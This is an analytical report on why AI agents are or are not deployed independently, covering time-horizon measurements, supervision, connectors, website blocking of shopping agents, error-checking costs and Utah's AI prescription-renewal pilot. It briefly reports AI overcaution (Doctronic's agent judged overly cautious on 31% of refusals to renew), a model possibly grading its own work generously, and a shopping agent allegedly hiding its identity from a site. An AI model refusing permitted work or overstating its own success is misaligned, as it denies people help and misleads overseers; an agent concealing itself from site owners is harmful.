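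As in METR's results, longer tasks failed more often in both products. But success falls so slowly with task length that small errors in the measured success rate change the estimated horizon a lot. If success falls from 60% at half an hour to 45% at five hours, the slope β is about 0.18, below METR's cut-off of 0.25. The corrected API horizon would be about two hours, the same as METR's, if Claude's marking was five percentage points too generous at every length, and about five hours if it was five points too harsh.

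Claude was grading its own work, so it may have graded generously. Appel and colleagues compared its judgments with a researcher's on a small set of chats, and used internal and synthetic examples for the API. They consider the measure reliable for direction but not exact. A model may also miss errors that only the user could notice, such as a report that follows the instructions but omits something the user's manager wanted.

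Users can raise an agent's success rate through the tasks they choose to give it, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose there are 100 tasks of the same length, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each task in one half and a 20% chance in the other. Given all 100, it would complete 50 on average. If users can partly tell which tasks are easier, and give it all of the easier half but only a quarter of the harder half, its expected success rate rises to 68%. Anthropic cites this kind of selection as one reason its results differ from METR's. Selection can also hide progress, because people may give a better model harder work.

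Human correction probably explains much of the difference between chat and the API. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task in one go. If a user divides the task into eight one-hour parts, checks each part, and allows up to three attempts at each, the chance of completing all eight is about 70%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the user notices every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance as the first, but it shows how supervision can lengthen the apparent horizon. The 19-hour figure describes what a person and Claude can do together, so it isn't evidence that people could leave Claude alone with 19-hour tasks.

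The API figure is closer to independent work, but each record is a single exchange, so Claude may judge one step in repairing a program without seeing whether the repair worked. The average API task would take a person 1.7 hours, and the average success rate was 49%, compared with about 56% on the fitted line at that length. The line may be higher because it gives every job task similar weight, so common tasks such as fixing software count for less than they do in the traffic.

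Naam found the opposite of Anthropic's result, with horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google far shorter than METR's measurements would suggest. The two findings are compatible because Naam used 80% success, while Appel and colleagues used 50%. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In Anthropic's API data, agents succeeded only about 60% of the time on even the shortest tasks, so there is no 80% horizon in the range studied.

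Success was higher in some domains outside coding. In chat, Claude judged that it had succeeded in 78% of conversations about managing personal life and 61% of those about developing software. The personal tasks would take a person 1.8 hours on average, and the software tasks 3.3 hours. Length explains little of this gap, because success in chat fell by only about one percentage point for each additional hour. Personal requests may be easier to satisfy, since many different meal plans can be acceptable, while a program may have to meet an exact specification.

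Claude's success rate alone is a weak guide to how much independence users give it. Conversations where it succeeded more and those where it succeeded less both scored about 3.5 on Anthropic's five-point autonomy scale. Experienced users don't consistently delegate more, either. Anthropic's *Learning curves* reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users, and about three points higher on the same kinds of task. Yet they were less likely to give Claude a whole task in one instruction and more likely to refine the work with it. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users approve fewer actions before Claude takes them.

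### Why software might lead on both measures

Software may lead on both measures because programmers build the agents and can try them on their own work first. They know what a good result looks like and already have the files and tools the agent needs. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) argue similarly in *The Customer Is the Builder* that organisations that understand a workflow, control its data and can check the results are better placed to build software for it.

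Usage data fit this explanation. Appel and colleagues found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in Claude use per person among US states. About 30% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users had such jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. But the data would look much the same if programmers used Claude more because it was better at programming.

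Anthropic is a more informative case because it has reorganised its work around agents in every department. Wilmers and colleagues found that staff there closed more sales per representative, processed more contracts and produced more code. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools. This suggests that professions outside software can benefit once someone builds agents into their work, although it doesn't show how closely the sales and contracts staff supervise the agents.

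Another cause of both long horizons and autonomy in software is that the work is easy to check, which makes models easier to train and their output easier to trust. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes of choosing a new research direction. Users, too, may not learn for months whether the agent chose well. Such work would have shorter horizons and closer supervision even if users ignored horizons.

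Even when code is tested, users need expertise to catch errors that the tests miss. Malo and colleagues cite a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. If checkability matters for delegation, it has to include the user's ability to recognise such errors.

Use may also lengthen horizons. A coding session can record the request, the agent's changes, the test results and the user's corrections. If the user allows it, the model's developer could train the next model on these records. Heavy use would then produce better agents, which would attract more use. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of a model's improvement came from such records.

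Part of the match may come from how researchers collect their data. METR needs tasks that a computer can score, which favours software, and the API data come from a product for people who write software. Both sources therefore probably cover software best.

### What evidence over time could show

A single snapshot cannot separate these causes, but they predict different sequences of events.

| Possible cause | What should happen | What would count against it |
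|---|---|---|
| Longer horizons lead people to delegate | Unsupervised work grows soon after a domain's horizon lengthens, among the same users of the same product | Users supervise just as closely after a large gain in ability |
| Programmers build for themselves first | Other professions catch up when they get suitable products, even if the model stays the same | They remain far behind despite having such products |
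| Checkable work is easier to train on and to delegate | At the same horizon, people delegate the tasks they can check and supervise the others | People delegate both kinds equally |
| Use supplies training data | Use grows first and the horizon lengthens later, mainly where developers can train on the records | Horizons grow just as fast in domains with few records |

Computer use suits the first comparison because its horizon seems to have risen quickly in 2026. Researchers could follow the same people before and after they switched to a newer model, and record what share of on-screen actions ran without approval. Suppose this share rose from 20% to 35%, while the share for a kind of task the new model was no better at rose from 40% to 45%. The five-point rise would reflect general changes, such as growing trust, and the other ten points of the computer-use rise would be evidence that ability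 mattered.

Existing trends do not show people steadily delegating more as models improve. Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude chat conversations in which users handed over a task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November, although software horizons grew throughout. They suggest that new features such as file creation and memory encouraged people to work more collaboratively with Claude.

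Automated sales outreach and market trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *Learning curves*. Over the same period, the overall share of automated use in the API fell sharply. Claude Code had grown to a large part of the traffic, so the fall may reflect more interactive coding in the sample rather than a change in how existing customers supervised their agents. Neither sales nor trading has a measured horizon, so it is unclear whether longer horizons caused the growth in those uses.

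As models improved, people brought more valuable work to Claude Code. Anthropic compared tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026, with increases in almost every kind of work. On METR's trend, software horizons would have roughly tripled in those seven months, though the two rates are not directly comparable because value and length are different measures. Better models or more experienced users would explain such a broad increase more easily than a change specific to programming would.

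Agents' ability could affect how much companies delegate to them even if companies respond slowly. Malo and colleagues found that agents' capacity to build software grew well before any broad change in what companies bought. In a McKinsey survey they cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents, but purchased software still gained share in US investment. If companies take a year to change their contracts and procedures, a study looking for more delegation within a month of a model's release would miss most of the effect.

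Such a study could also reach the wrong conclusion by using the wrong horizon. Naam reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A researcher who measured ability by METR's trend might conclude that employees were reluctant to delegate, when the agents had improved less at the employees' work than the trend implied.

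## Access, tools and organisation as limits on deployment

People may also leave an agent unused, or supervise it closely, because it lacks something it needs to do the job inside an organisation: permission to enter the right systems, a reliable way to act in them, the information the work depends on, or a workflow in which somebody accepts its output. A better model does not automatically provide any of these.

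One missing condition can be enough to prevent a firm from deploying an agent. In an earlier study of business use from September 2025, Appel and colleagues compared this to the O-ring theory in economics, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A task might need reasoning the model can't do, data the firm can't retrieve or approval that regulators haven't given, and any one of these could prevent adoption.

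### What a code repository supplies

A code repository, a shared store of a program's files and their history, already meets most of these conditions. A developer has permission to download the project and propose changes, and can give an agent the same permission. The agent can work through text commands rather than a graphical interface. Most of the information it needs is in one place: the code, a record of who changed each line, descriptions of known bugs, and tests that define what the program should do.

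Repositories also come with a workflow for checking changes. A contributor submits changes, automatic tests run, and a colleague reads the changes before adding them to the main version. Programmers developed this procedure to check one another's work, but an agent's changes can go through it too. If a change causes trouble later, a developer can often restore the earlier version.

Even in software, agents cannot access some information, such as the reasons for a design that only its author remembers. Appel and colleagues describe access to a central repository as straightforward only in principle. They contrast it with planning a sales strategy for an important customer. The firm's customer database holds some of the relevant facts, but only account managers, marketers and outside contacts know the rest.

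### An expense claim across several systems

OSWorld 2.0 includes a task similar to filing an employee's expense claim after a conference. It gives the agent access to the inbox, the bank and the policy document. In a real company, the agent could run into problems with each of these.

The hotel invoice is on a travel agency's website, the card charges are on the bank's, and the other receipts are in the employee's email. The employee can log in to all three, but the bank sends a code to the employee's phone, and the company forbids staff from sharing passwords with outside software. The agent therefore has permission to read only the email.

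The employee downloads the missing records, and the agent moves on to the expenses program. The program's programming interface lets other software export approved claims but not create new ones, so the agent has to fill in the form on the screen. It is less reliable at this than at creating claims with code.

Suppose an agent is preparing an employee's expense claim for a hotel that cost $260 a night, and company policy allows $200. The employee's manager agreed to the higher price in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Without a record of that agreement, the agent will either claim too little or submit a claim that breaks the policy.

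Finally, the form requires the employee to certify that the expenses are genuine, and the finance department has no procedure for claims prepared by an agent. The employee therefore opens every receipt before signing, so the agent saves some typing but does almost nothing independently.

A rough calculation shows why the company should find out which condition fails most often. Suppose the agent has the permissions it needs for 90% of claims, can operate the form correctly for 90%, and has the information it needs for 50%, and the finance department accepts 90% of what it submits. If these chances are independent, about 36% of claims go through without extra help. A better model that operates the form correctly for 99% of claims raises the figure to 40%. If managers instead record their exceptions, so that the agent has the information it needs for 90% of claims, the figure rises to 66% with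 the same model.

### How much information complex work requires

Appel and colleagues looked for signs of an information bottleneck in a million Anthropic API records from August 2025. Customers pay for every token they send, which gives them a reason to include only what Claude needs, so input length roughly measures how much information a task requires. The researchers used output length as a rough measure of the task's complexity.

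Task types with 1% more input had only 0.38% more output. At that rate, a task with six times as much input has about twice as much output. The researchers concluded that limited access to information might constrain complex uses more than the model's ability does.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Input length accounted for only about 29% of the variation in output length, and the researchers acknowledge that some models perform worse with long inputs, which could produce a similar pattern. The records also contain only the requests that customers sent, so they can't show how many projects a firm abandoned because the necessary information was scattered across its offices.

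Another result in the same study suggests that capability limits use more than access does. People using Claude's chat product can paste in whatever information a task needs, while API customers usually have to build software that supplies it, yet the two groups use Claude for partly similar work. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of chat use and 44% of API use, and office and administrative tasks made up 8% and 10%. If access were the main constraint, we might expect larger differences. Appel and colleagues took such similarities as a sign that the model's abilities often drive adoption. However, education made up 12% of chat use and only 4% of API use, and the similarity in computing tasks may only reflect that programmers are common in both groups.

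### Connectors and reusable instructions

A connector lets an agent read or change records in another program without using that program's on-screen interface. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard used by the 177,000 tools examined in *How are AI agents used?* In the expense example, a connector to the bank could supply the card charges, and one to the expenses program could create the claim.

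Connectors matter most for office work because its records are usually spread across many programs. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* describes reports, messages and spreadsheets as largely stuck in the software that produced them. Codex can now connect to email, calendars, documents and messaging programs such as Slack and Teams, so a user can schedule a morning briefing that draws on several of them.

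OpenAI distributes some connectors in "plugins", which can combine MCP settings with "skills". A skill is a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference files. A finance team could write a skill that explains how to assign accounting codes to travel expenses and when to ask a manager about an exception. This would give the agent knowledge that a new employee normally picks up from colleagues.

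The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June, according to Johnston and colleagues. Outside OpenAI, people used skills mainly in technical workflows, such as checking code and managing applications. Inside OpenAI, skills had spread further into office work, and 50.9% of conversations about collaboration used at least one.

These figures measure connector use only indirectly. Some skills that come with Codex, such as the one for generating images, connect to nothing, so the share of people who used a connector could be much lower. Still, the difference in where people use skills suggests that OpenAI's staff have adapted the agent to office work more than its customers have.

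### The same agent inside and outside OpenAI

The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues offers the best evidence on organisational conditions because it compares three groups of Codex or ChatGPT users who have access to a similar product.

| Measure, to 11 June 2026 | OpenAI staff | Outside organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using either product who used Codex in the past 28 days | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
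| Codex's share of output tokens | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who used a skill in the past week | 96.2% | 30.4% | 25.7% |

Differences this large are hard to explain by the model's ability alone, but token shares exaggerate how many people have switched. Under 1% of individuals produced 16.5% of the tokens, so the average Codex user must have generated at least 20 times as much text with Codex as the average person did with ChatGPT. If each agent request produced 50 times as many tokens as a chat, someone who made one agent request for every ten chats would get 83% of their tokens from Codex.

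OpenAI employs an unusual number of engineers, so comparing people within the same profession is more informative. The average engineer there produced 99% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 26.8% at outside organisations. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI produced more than 85% with Codex, according to OpenAI, while the average legal worker elsewhere produced 1.9%. Because the differences within professions are so large, the mix of jobs can't explain most of the overall gap.

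Codex use also spread quickly inside OpenAI. In January 2026, engineers already produced more than half of their tokens with Codex, but the share in legal and recruiting was close to zero. It rose to about 20% by early April and to about 75% within another month. Codex is unlikely to have become almost four times better at legal work in a month, though a smaller improvement could have made it good enough for a whole department to switch.

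The cause of the growth is hard to isolate because OpenAI's models and product both improved during those months. Codex began as a command-line tool, which few lawyers would have used. OpenAI launched a desktop app in February and later updated it for office work. The company attributes the growth partly to stronger models and new features.

Outside organisations could use the improved product too, yet their legal staff had barely adopted it by June 2026. Unless OpenAI's employees had much better versions than its customers, the model and the app alone can't explain the difference. But outside organisations may just be adopting it later, as Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's own usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like outside organisations' usage in June 2026. If other companies are about six months to a year behind, their lawyers should begin to catch up by mid-2027. If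 those lawyers remain far behind even with good models and apps, conditions inside their companies become a more convincing explanation.

OpenAI's employees also face no limits on their Codex use. Price probably explains only part of the gap. In Anthropic's API data, Appel and colleagues found that a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, after adjusting for differences between tasks. By that estimate, halving the price would raise use by about 22%. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it compares kinds of task rather than employees with and without a budget. Unlimited use also means employees don't have to ask for approval, which may matter more to a lawyer than the price.

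Training is harder to rule out, because the jump in legal and recruiting coincided with a company-wide effort to adopt Codex that included training sessions and regular feedback. That supports the integration explanation if the sessions helped people fit the agent into their work. But employees may also have used Codex because their employer makes it and wanted them to. The data can't separate useful delegation from enthusiasm or pressure. The median legal employee produced 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that doesn't mean the department did 13 times as much legal work.

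OpenAI was also measuring its own product. The study's six authors were all company employees or paid contractors, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records. Codex share also doesn't count use of other companies' agents, so a lawyer outside OpenAI who uses one of those, and ChatGPT for quick questions, would have a Codex share of zero.

A company could test the integration limit more directly by connecting teams to its records at different times. Suppose it gives 40 teams the same agent and training in March, then connects 20 of them, chosen at random, that month and the other 20 in June. If the teams connected first let the agent complete many more tasks without help in April and May, access would be the likely cause. The Codex comparison has no such control, so it supports the broad claim that conditions inside an organisation matter but does not show how much of the effect comes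 from access. It also measures how much people use the agent rather than how independently it works.

### Reorganising the work

Access to AI may achieve little if everyone keeps working as before. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025) that gave workers an AI assistant built into office software for email, meetings and writing. The assistant saved people time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that it changed which tasks they did or how many. It was not a modern agent, so agents might have larger effects.

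The usual historical comparison is with electricity. Early factories often replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else in place. Larger gains came when owners used many small motors and could arrange machines to suit the work rather than the source of power. The change took decades, partly because owners had to rebuild their plants. Johnston and colleagues expect agents to spread faster because a team can try a new workflow without replacing any buildings or machinery.

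An important choice in deploying agents is how to divide a process between them and people. If an agent can do three steps of a six-step process and alternates with a person, the work changes hands five times, and each time somebody has to notice that it is ready and understand what has happened so far. If the company can put the agent's three steps first, the work changes hands once. Demirer and colleagues, whose work the Codex study cites, found that AI brings the largest productivity gains when it can carry out a continuous chain of steps.

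OpenAI's staff have changed how they work more than its customers have. In one week of June 2026, 89.3% of Codex users at OpenAI had at least two agents working at the same time at some point, and 28.6% had five or more. Most outside users never ran two at once. To run five agents at once, a company has to organise a supply of separate tasks and a way to review the results. It also takes experience, and OpenAI's staff had been using Codex heavily for longer.

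### Websites that refuse agents

A company can connect an agent to its own systems, but shopping, travel and many office errands depend on websites run by others, who may not want agents there. Some sites blocked the agents in the ClawBench tests as suspected bots, and Amazon has sued the maker of a browser agent.

Amazon changed its robots.txt file in August 2025 to restrict bots from several AI companies, PPC Land reported. The file is a public list telling bots which pages to avoid, and it works only if they comply. In November, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, which can shop in a customer's account. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud, saying it concealed when an agent was shopping and refused to stop.

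The case is about whose permission an agent needs. In March 2026 a district judge found that Perplexity's agent, Comet, probably had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of Amazon accounts (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), so the ban never took effect.

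On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It reasoned that anti-hacking law applies to the person who enters a computer system, and that the customer had done so, using the agent as a tool. Comet's design was central to the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the agent takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

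The ruling did not require Amazon to admit agents. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it was made at a preliminary stage, covers only two anti-hacking statutes, and leaves open claims based on a website's terms of service. The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

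Amazon has begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping on its site. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that unauthorised agents broke the terms the users had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, partly for security reasons. It said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta says that Muse can use passwords but cannot see them. Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping customers on its own pages, where it shows advertisements and personal recommendations, and it has developed its own AI shopping assistant. Whichever reason matters most, Meta can't end the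 block just by making Muse better at shopping.

### Would a more capable agent need less integration?

If agents could use any program as well as a person can, companies might not need to build connectors for them. An agent could log in with an employee's account, read the screen, search old emails for missing facts and ask a colleague if it didn't find them. On this view, connectors make up for what agents can't yet do, and integration will become less of a problem as models improve.

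This is plausible for the mechanics of using software. The expenses program in the earlier example would need no new programming interface if the agent could fill in its form reliably. Comet can already shop on Amazon from screenshots, without a connector. A better agent could also get more information from scattered records, for instance by noticing that a manager had mentioned the hotel in an email.

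Greater ability does much less to secure permission. Amazon and Perplexity went to court because Comet could use Amazon's store without Amazon's cooperation. More independent agents might have a weaker legal position. Cooley notes that the court left open a different result if an agent had greater autonomy or if its maker's servers communicated directly with the website. An agent that runs on its maker's servers and shops overnight, while the customer's computer is off, would be harder to describe as the customer's tool.

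An agent also cannot read a conversation that nobody recorded. It can ask the manager whether the expensive hotel was acceptable, but this involves a person again and delays the claim until they answer. The finance department still has to decide whether to accept a claim that no employee has checked.

Companies may also want connectors for agents that can work without them, because connectors can restrict what an agent does. An agent that works through an employee's account can often do everything the employee can, including reading private messages or approving a payment. A connector can limit it to reading receipts and creating draft expense claims. This limit becomes more useful as agents can do more on a screen, so better models could give companies another reason to invest in connectors.

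## Errors, checking and liability as limits on deployment

An agent can have the ability and access to do a job and still not be worth using, because its mistakes cost too much or are too hard to find. Whether it is worth using depends on how the cost of checking and correcting its work compares with the cost of having a person do the job.

### When handing over a task pays

Suppose a person would charge C to do a task. If an agent does it instead, someone spends k checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the check catches the error with probability d, and a person then does the task after all, for C. If the check misses the error, the loss is L. Leaving out the price of running the agent, handing over the task is cheaper on average when

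k + (1 − p) × [d × C + (1 − d) × L] < C.

The table applies this to two invented tasks, each of which would cost $100 to do by hand.

| | Code with tests | Legal filing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking (k) | $10 | $40 |
| Chance that the check catches an error (d) | 90% | 50% |
| Loss from a missed error (L) | $200 | $5,000 |
| Success rate above which delegation pays | 18% | 97.6% |
| Success rate above which checking no longer pays | 89% | 98.4% |

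A failed coding task costs $110 on average because tests usually catch the error before it does damage. A failed legal filing costs $2,550, so the law firm can tolerate only about one failure in 42.

Checking helps the programmer far more than the lawyer. A $10 test run lowers the coding agent's required success rate from 50% to 18%. The lawyer's $40 review lowers the required rate for the filing only from 98% to 97.6%, because the review is expensive and misses half the errors. A real law firm would also struggle to estimate d, since it may never hear about some errors it misses.

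Checking an agent's work is worth the cost only while k is less than (1 − p) × d × (L − C), so once the agent is reliable enough, checking costs more than the errors it prevents. For the coding task, it makes sense to use the agent and check its work at success rates from 18% to 89%, but for the filing, that range is less than one percentage point wide. Coding's large share of agent activity and its modest autonomy scores are what we would expect if much coding work fell in the wider range.

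### Horizons at high reliability

Under METR's logistic model with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds at least 97.6% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 13 minutes or less, which is the 50% horizon halved 6.2 times. For the coding task, where an 18% success rate is enough, the same agent would be worth using on jobs of up to about 91 hours, if the costs stayed in proportion.

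The longest job worth delegating is therefore about 420 times longer for code than for filings, even though the agent is equally capable at both. In 2025, METR found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times longer for software than for computer use. Differences in stakes could in principle matter more than the differences in ability that METR measured.

The 13-minute and 91-hour figures are both extrapolations, and the 13-minute figure could be badly wrong. For example, an agent that misreads one instruction in thirty would never reach 97.6% on filings, however short they were.

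METR does not publish time horizons at 99% reliability, and one of its researchers thinks current benchmarks cannot measure them. The researcher estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, whereas its Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 across all lengths. If an agent passes 300 independent tasks without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. At the same confidence level, an agent that passes 50 out of 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

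The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible or wrongly marked, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Coding benchmarks fall some way short of that standard. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real software projects can reject correct solutions, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a rate similar to the 50% horizon's, because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If so, the prediction that the 13-minute figure will double when the 50% horizon doubles is safer than the figure itself.

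### Errors that automatic tests miss

The coding example assumes that tests catch nine errors in ten. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions in full and judged none ready to merge into a project's main version. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one did not do the task correctly.

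METR (2026) repeated the comparison with people who maintain such projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. After METR adjusted for this, the agents still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

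Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, but others only had poor style, so the results do not mean that half of all tested code is dangerous. METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model it included was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

The results mean careful users have to read the code as well as run the tests. If reading the code raises the cost of checking from $10 to $40, the coding agent's required success rate rises from 18% to 45%. But a rejected change is often worth repairing. METR estimated that its 15 submissions would take 42 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for people to do the original work. If a caught error costs only the same fraction of C, the required success rate falls to about 12%, even with the $40 review.

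METR's repair times are rough guesses by people who could see the finished human version, and may be too low. In a separate METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Errors also do less harm when someone can reverse them. Anthropic sampled a million tool calls and classed only 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible.

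The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much larger than the share of calls that are irreversible. An agent might make nine calls to look up an order and draft a reply, then a tenth, irreversible call to send it. If the average job took ten calls and no job had more than one irreversible call, 8% of jobs would include one. Some of the calls may have been tests rather than real work.

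Reversible actions can also do lasting harm. An agent that shows a patient's records to the wrong person changes nothing in the database, but no one can undo the disclosure. The figure may also be low because people keep irreversible actions away from agents, so it does not show that caution is unnecessary.

Retrieving medical records and moving reactive chemicals had much lower autonomy scores than meeting reminders, as we would expect if higher stakes limit independence. But the riskiest group of actions that Anthropic lists, planting hidden code that steals access keys, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic expects many of its riskiest groups to be security evaluations, in which case the real stakes were probably low.

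### Prescriptions in Utah

Health care has explicit rules about who may act. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. Up to the third level, a person authorises each action for each patient. From the fourth, the system can act within set bounds without that authorisation.

US state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In January 2026, Utah made an exception for an AI agent from Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it kept to a contract with safety and privacy protections (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration signalled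 that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

Doctronic needed the waiver to launch, so the rule had limited deployment, but lifting it did not lead to much unsupervised work. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The agent works alone only after that. Of 2,317 requests between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600, and seven months into the pilot doctors were still reviewing its decisions.

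In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Agreement rises to 97% if a renewal is considered appropriate when either of two doctors thought so. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure. Doctors judged 31% of the agent's decisions not to renew "overly cautious". Doctronic can adjust the agent to approve more requests, which would save doctors' time but might let more bad renewals through.

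In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the agent over a safety concern. If doctors had reviewed about 600 renewals, the rate would be about 2%. At that rate, renewing without review would save money only if the average missed error cost less than about 46 times as much as having a doctor handle the renewal.

That is plausible for many medicines on the list. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of them low risk, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. A State of Utah presentation describes the risks as generally mild in the cases where doctors and the AI disagreed. The pilot therefore has an agent doing some of the safer work in a high-stakes field.

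Some of the listed medicines, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require regular blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that Doctronic's public materials do not show whether the agent can see laboratory results. If it can't, it cannot notice an abnormal result and refer the case to a doctor, which makes serious errors more likely. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the pilot, but *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has four such pilots and that two large health systems have joined the experiment.

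### Required review and hospitals' own caution

In November 2026, Utah published a draft law that defines when a person has meaningfully reviewed an AI's output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient, and be able to change it, before it took effect. Checking a sample would not count, and neither would approval by someone with too many outputs or too little time to judge them. In the delegation condition, such hurried approval has a low k but also a low d. Systems that act without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's.

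Anthropic, which sells the models behind many agents, argues against rules that make people approve every action. It expects such rules to add friction without necessarily making agents safer, because experienced users tend to step in only when needed. But its evidence comes mostly from programming, where a user can often undo a bad change. In healthcare, a patient may have taken the wrong medicine before anyone reads the agent's log.

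Rules can also allow AI to do only part of a task. California's SB 903 allows AI to calculate the result of a screening questionnaire but not to interpret it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). The same article cites Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration, who observes that an agent can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician can. One flaw in an agent could therefore cause the same error in the care of thousands of patients, which makes L hard to estimate from individual cases.

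Hospitals are cautious about agents even where no rule requires a person to review each action. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that health systems were "deeply concerned" about agents in high-risk uses. He said that in most states the health care provider is liable if an AI tool harms a patient. Hospitals and AI companies are in a standoff over who should control the agents and be responsible for them.

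The distinction between rules and caution is less clear for liability, because it determines who pays for a missed error but not how anyone must check for one. In the invented legal example, if the agent's developer agreed to bear half of each $5,000 loss, the law firm would need a success rate of 95.4% instead of 97.6%. The firm would have less reason to avoid errors, even though they would still do the same harm.

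Under Utah's draft, patients harmed by a system that acts before review could recover full damages from its developer, or from anyone else with the practical ability to configure it or switch it off. This would give developers more reason to be careful but could also deter hospitals from setting up such systems. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, though its terms of service cap damages and require arbitration. Mello notes that courts have not yet settled who is liable.

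Fear of liability could make human checking worse. In a Brown University experiment described by Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but only 48.8% did among people told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Radiologists who expect such verdicts have a reason to go along with an AI even when they think it is wrong, which would make their review catch fewer of its errors.

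### Law and finance

In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, or the party must if they have no lawyer. The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the contents. An agent can write the draft, but a person is still responsible for it, and lawyers must judge how much checking is reasonable. Anthropic points out that in some fields, checking an agent's output takes the same expertise as producing it. If checking a filing costs as much as writing one (k = C), delegation cannot save money at any success rate.

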